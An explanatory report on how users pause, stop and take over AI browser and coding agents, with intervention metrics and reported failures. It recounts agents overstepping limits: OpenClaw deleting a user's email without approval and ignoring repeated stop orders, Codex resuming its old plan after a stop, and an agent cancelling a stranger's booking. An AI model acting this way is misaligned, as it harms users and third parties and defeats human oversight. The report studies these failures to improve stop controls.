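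According to Anthropic's product page *Claude in Chrome*, the agent waits for the user before making a purchase or doing anything the user can't undo. Acceptance rates would also mean something different for purchases, because a buyer might decline to pay over a high delivery charge even though the agent has done everything correctly.

The finding most applicable to other agents is probably that people approve most of an agent's requests and reduce the number of requests when they can. The interruption rates of 5% and 9% are specific to Claude Code, and there is no good reason to expect the same rates in browser agents.

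### Missing figures for browser agents

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of a browser agent. It covers millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries in Comet, Perplexity's browser, from July to October 2025. The researchers, most of them at Perplexity, report who uses the agent, how much and for what. Shopping made up 10% of the requests in which the agent took action, and managing accounts made up 7%. The task categories include making purchases, sending emails and trading stocks, so some users were delegating tasks with commit points. The results don't show whether anyone paused the agent, took over from it or refused a confirmation.

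Anthropic's August announcement for Claude in Chrome reports how well the agent resists attacks but not how often users intervene. OpenAI's approval figures are for Codex used as a programming agent, and Google does not appear to have published any for Gemini in Chrome.

Makers could start with the measure that Huq and colleagues used in their experiment, the number of interventions divided by all actions. Several other counts would show what those interventions achieved:

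- pauses, stops and takeovers per task, separated from ordinary messages and from takeovers the agent requested
- confirmations that users approved, refused or left unanswered, by type of action and with the time taken to respond
- stops that arrived before the commit point, and stops that arrived too late
- approved actions that users soon tried to reverse, for example by cancelling an order
- takeovers after which the user handed back control and the agent finished the task
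- tasks during which the user had the agent's page open.

To avoid the weaknesses of Claude Code's figures, makers would need to break these counts down by approval mode and follow the same users over time. They would also need to report the counts both per user and per task, because a few people do much of the delegating. In the Comet study, the 4.3% of users who had access from the first day made 18.9% of the agent requests.

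Developers can log most pauses, confirmations and takeovers without reading the user's pages, because these are button presses in their own software. They have more difficulty recording whether a stop came in time to prevent a purchase, because the evidence is often in the shop's order history. They could ask a sample of users who pressed stop what happened next, or run the agent on test shops whose orders they can see.

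## Reported failures of stopping and taking over

In February 2026, an agent kept deleting a researcher's email after she had typed three messages telling it to stop. It stopped only when she ended its processes on the computer running it. Other users have reported takeover screens that froze, tasks that seemed paused after the user gave approval, and stop buttons that left work running. Most stop-button reports concern programming agents, not agents that use websites.

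### The OpenClaw inbox case

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. In this case, it handled her mail through terminal commands instead of clicking in a browser. OpenClaw is not an AI laboratory's browser product, although its creator had announced about a week earlier that he was joining OpenAI.

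Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, reproduces Yue's posts of 23 February and describes her screenshots. She had told OpenClaw to check her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages without her approval. The screenshots show what she typed:

- 6:00 pm: a question about what the agent was doing
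- 6:01 pm: "Do not do that"
- 6:02 pm: "Stop don't do anything"
- 6:03 pm: "STOP OPENCLAW"

The agent kept running commands. Comments in the commands describe moving all mail from before 15 February to the trash, except messages on a keep list, and repeating this until all the old mail was gone.

Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

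Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds of emails. The commands apparently moved messages to the trash, so she may have been able to restore them.

All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer said the story might not be real, partly because she never tried the single word "stop". But the weakness she described was real, since OpenClaw soon changed how it handled such messages.

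#### How the approval instruction got lost

Yue blames compaction for the deletions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. The contents of her large inbox also counted towards the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The summary apparently kept the task but dropped the instruction to wait for her approval.

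The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful trials could not have revealed the problem. The shoe buyer could have the same problem if they told an agent to ask before ordering and then had it compare dozens of shops. A confirmation check in the harness would still work after compaction because it does not depend on the conversation record.

After the incident, the agent added Yue's rule to a memory file that survives compaction. The rule is now less likely to disappear, but the model may still not follow it.

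#### Why the typed orders failed

OpenClaw's harness can abort a run without relying on the model, but only if the user's whole message is one of certain phrases. According to a reply to Yue on X, quoted by PC Gamer, a plain "stop" would have worked. Her three orders used additional or different words, and the harness evidently did not treat them as stop commands.

OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list in test version 2026.2.24, whose number suggests a date one day after Yue's posts. According to the release notes, this version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and it accepts orders with punctuation, such as "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The notes do not mention Yue, but her case probably prompted the change. As of October 2026, the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* contains all three of her orders.

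Exact matching against a list of stop phrases prevents false alarms, such as ending the run when a user asks the agent to "stop at the shop's returns page". But a frightened user may say something that is not on the list, such as "Stop deleting my emails".

As of October, OpenClaw by default continues the current work and passes any other message to the model the next time the model runs. If the agent has just started a command that loops through an inbox, the message may not reach the model until the loop has finished. The default may have been different in February. It is therefore unclear whether the model received Yue's orders and carried on, or whether they were still waiting when she reached the Mac mini.

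Users can choose an "interrupt" setting, which makes any new message abort the current run. This would suit someone who wants to stop the agent by typing a correction, but even a harmless question such as "How far have you got?" would end the run.

Background processes need a separate command to stop them. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to kill such a process, so a user who has just stopped an agent that was doing damage may have to ask it to act again.

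### Faults in ChatGPT's cloud browser

#### The frozen takeover screen

A MacStories reviewer tried ChatGPT's cloud browser the day after OpenAI added support for signed-in websites in August 2026. The reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and on others the takeover screen froze or the login panel was missing.

On an iPhone, the reviewer took over and solved a CAPTCHA on Apple's site for affiliate links after several attempts. ChatGPT then continued the task and retrieved the data. The login carried over to the Mac, so a user whose takeover screen fails on one device may be able to sign in on another and continue.

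The reviewer lost time but reported no unwanted action, because the agent had stopped to wait for help. A frozen screen would be more dangerous if the user were taking over to prevent a mistake. For example, a shoe buyer who saw the wrong size in the basket but could not operate the remote browser would have to stop the task from the conversation.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the fault. Its November help page still lists takeover as available on phones and computers, but this does not show that the feature now works in Safari.

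#### Tasks that appeared paused

In July 2026, OpenAI warned on its help page that a task on iOS might appear paused after the user approved an action. If the task did not resume, OpenAI advised users to reopen the conversation or continue on the web. It also warned that the final screenshot could be blank even when the task had succeeded, and advised checking the result before trying again.

Readers cannot tell from the notice whether the agent had really paused or the phone was showing an old status. The difference matters after an approval, because restarting could repeat an action that has already worked, such as sending a business a request for a quote.

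The cloud browser could not yet sign in or pay, so a repeated action would usually have been annoying without costing the user money. A month later, OpenAI allowed signed-in sessions, in which a repeated action could cost more. It is unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the fault by then.

### Stop buttons in programming tools

In many of the reported failures, terminal commands started by a programming agent kept running after the user pressed stop. These reports are only indirect evidence about browser agents, but both kinds of agent need a harness that stops any work in progress as well as the conversation.

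#### Codex

In the OpenAI forum post *when i click stop it, does not stop as well*, chaeril reports that the stop button in Codex did not work and that Codex later restarted itself, after which the earlier commands were gone. A reply lists four similar bug reports. According to its summaries, one describes a stop button that has no effect on running terminal commands, and another describes cancelled tasks that continue in the background. In a third, the stop fails and the active turn can become invisible after a restart, so the user would not see a turn to stop.

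In *Unable to cancel Codex task*, the cancel button on the web version produced the error "Failed to cancel task". Another participant advised letting the task finish, since the result would not affect the code repository and OpenAI's servers would end any task that ran too long. That advice may be reasonable for a programmer who can discard the result, but it would not help someone whose agent was about to place an order.

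An agent can also stop when told to and then resume its old plan. *Codex “Stop” works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction* describes Codex doing this after a user stopped it and gave it a new instruction. The evidence is weak because the user says ChatGPT wrote the report.

#### Cursor

In a case reported on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent displayed "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." but immediately began looking for Python cache files and kept running commands. A reply in the thread *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat* called this a critical bug and suggested closing the terminal, restarting Cursor or, as a last resort, closing the chat tab.

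The agent wrote "Stopped", but that did not prove the harness had halted. A user who read the message and left the desk would not have noticed the new commands.

A related report, *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, describes an agent that continued after the user pressed stop during such a pause. According to the reply, this was a known issue and a fix was under way. The failure would be especially serious if the agent had paused for approval, because the user could press stop to refuse the command and the agent could continue anyway.

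*Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* concerns an earlier version of Cursor, from September 2025. The user found processes still running after cancelling the agent and pointed out that two builds of the same project could then interfere with each other. Immediately restarting a task after stopping the agent may therefore make matters worse.

#### Antigravity and Claude Code

In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment, reported that finished commands still appeared to be running and left processes that the user could not cancel. The user saw the same fault with two Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that Antigravity was the likely cause. Changing the model is a useful test because a fault that persists across models from two companies probably lies in the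 harness.

Another Antigravity report, *Bug Report*, describes a fault similar to the iOS one. After a user approved a command, the task stayed in its "running" state indefinitely. A second task was pending, and the user could neither stop it nor see what it was doing.

In February 2026, Claude Code added a remote-control feature that lets users direct a session on their computer from a phone or the web. Willison tried it the day after its release and found that when the program was restarted on the computer, the remote session showed unexplained errors instead of a notice that the session had ended. A user away from the computer might not know whether the work had stopped. Willison expected Anthropic to fix such problems quickly.

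### Sorting the failures by cause

A case can have more than one cause. For example, Yue's agent lost an instruction, her typed orders failed, and the control that finally worked was on another device.

| Cause | Reported case | What worked or might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The control was out of reach | Yue could not end OpenClaw's processes from her phone | Going to the Mac mini worked; a stop button on the phone might have helped |
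| The model did not act on a message | Codex returned to its old plan; possibly Yue's orders to OpenClaw | A halt in the harness before the model reads the message |
| The interface or harness failed | ChatGPT's takeover screen froze; Cursor continued after a stop | Another device for ChatGPT; closing the terminal for Cursor |
| The effect was already committed | OpenClaw had trashed some of Yue's emails before she stopped it | Restoring the emails; approval before each deletion |

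A user can have the right device in hand and still not know how to stop the agent. Yue could have typed "stop" on her phone, but apparently nothing in the chat told her that this word worked differently from her other orders. With a visible button, she would not have needed to know the word. A user can also be too far away to use a control. For example, Anthropic provides the Esc key for stopping Claude Code, but someone on a train cannot press it on a Mac at home.

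When a typed order to stop fails, users can rarely tell from the screen whether the model misjudged the message or the harness delivered it too late. Better training might help a model that misreads such orders, but it won't help if the message is still in a queue. Developers can check the harness's log to see when it passed the message to the model.

A stop control cannot help if the user learns of an action only afterwards. In August 2026, Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking website. The agent had tested the flaw by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of a waiting list, and reported that its own user had already moved from fourth to third place. The quotation does not show whether the user had asked for such a test. Nobody is reported to have tried to stop the agent, so this was not a failed stop. The loss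 fell on a stranger who had no control over the agent, and only a check before the cancellation could have prevented it.

### How common such failures are

Case reports show that a failure is possible, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often people use the control. Ten user reports of a broken stop button in a month could mean ten failures in 1,000 presses or in 10 million.

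People are more likely to post about a stop that failed than about one that worked. Yue's job also made her case unusually newsworthy, and many articles repeated the same few posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) links only one news report to the case, and its editors created the entry almost four months after the event. Article counts and database entry counts would therefore give very different impressions of the incident.

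Other failures probably go unreported. A user may not notice that a command is still running in the background, or may restart the program without looking for the cause. An agent with few users will also get few complaints, so few reports do not show that an agent's stop button is reliable.

The reports are more useful for designing tests. A developer can press stop during a long command or while an approval is pending, then check which processes are still running. Repeating the test from a phone would show whether the control also works away from the computer.
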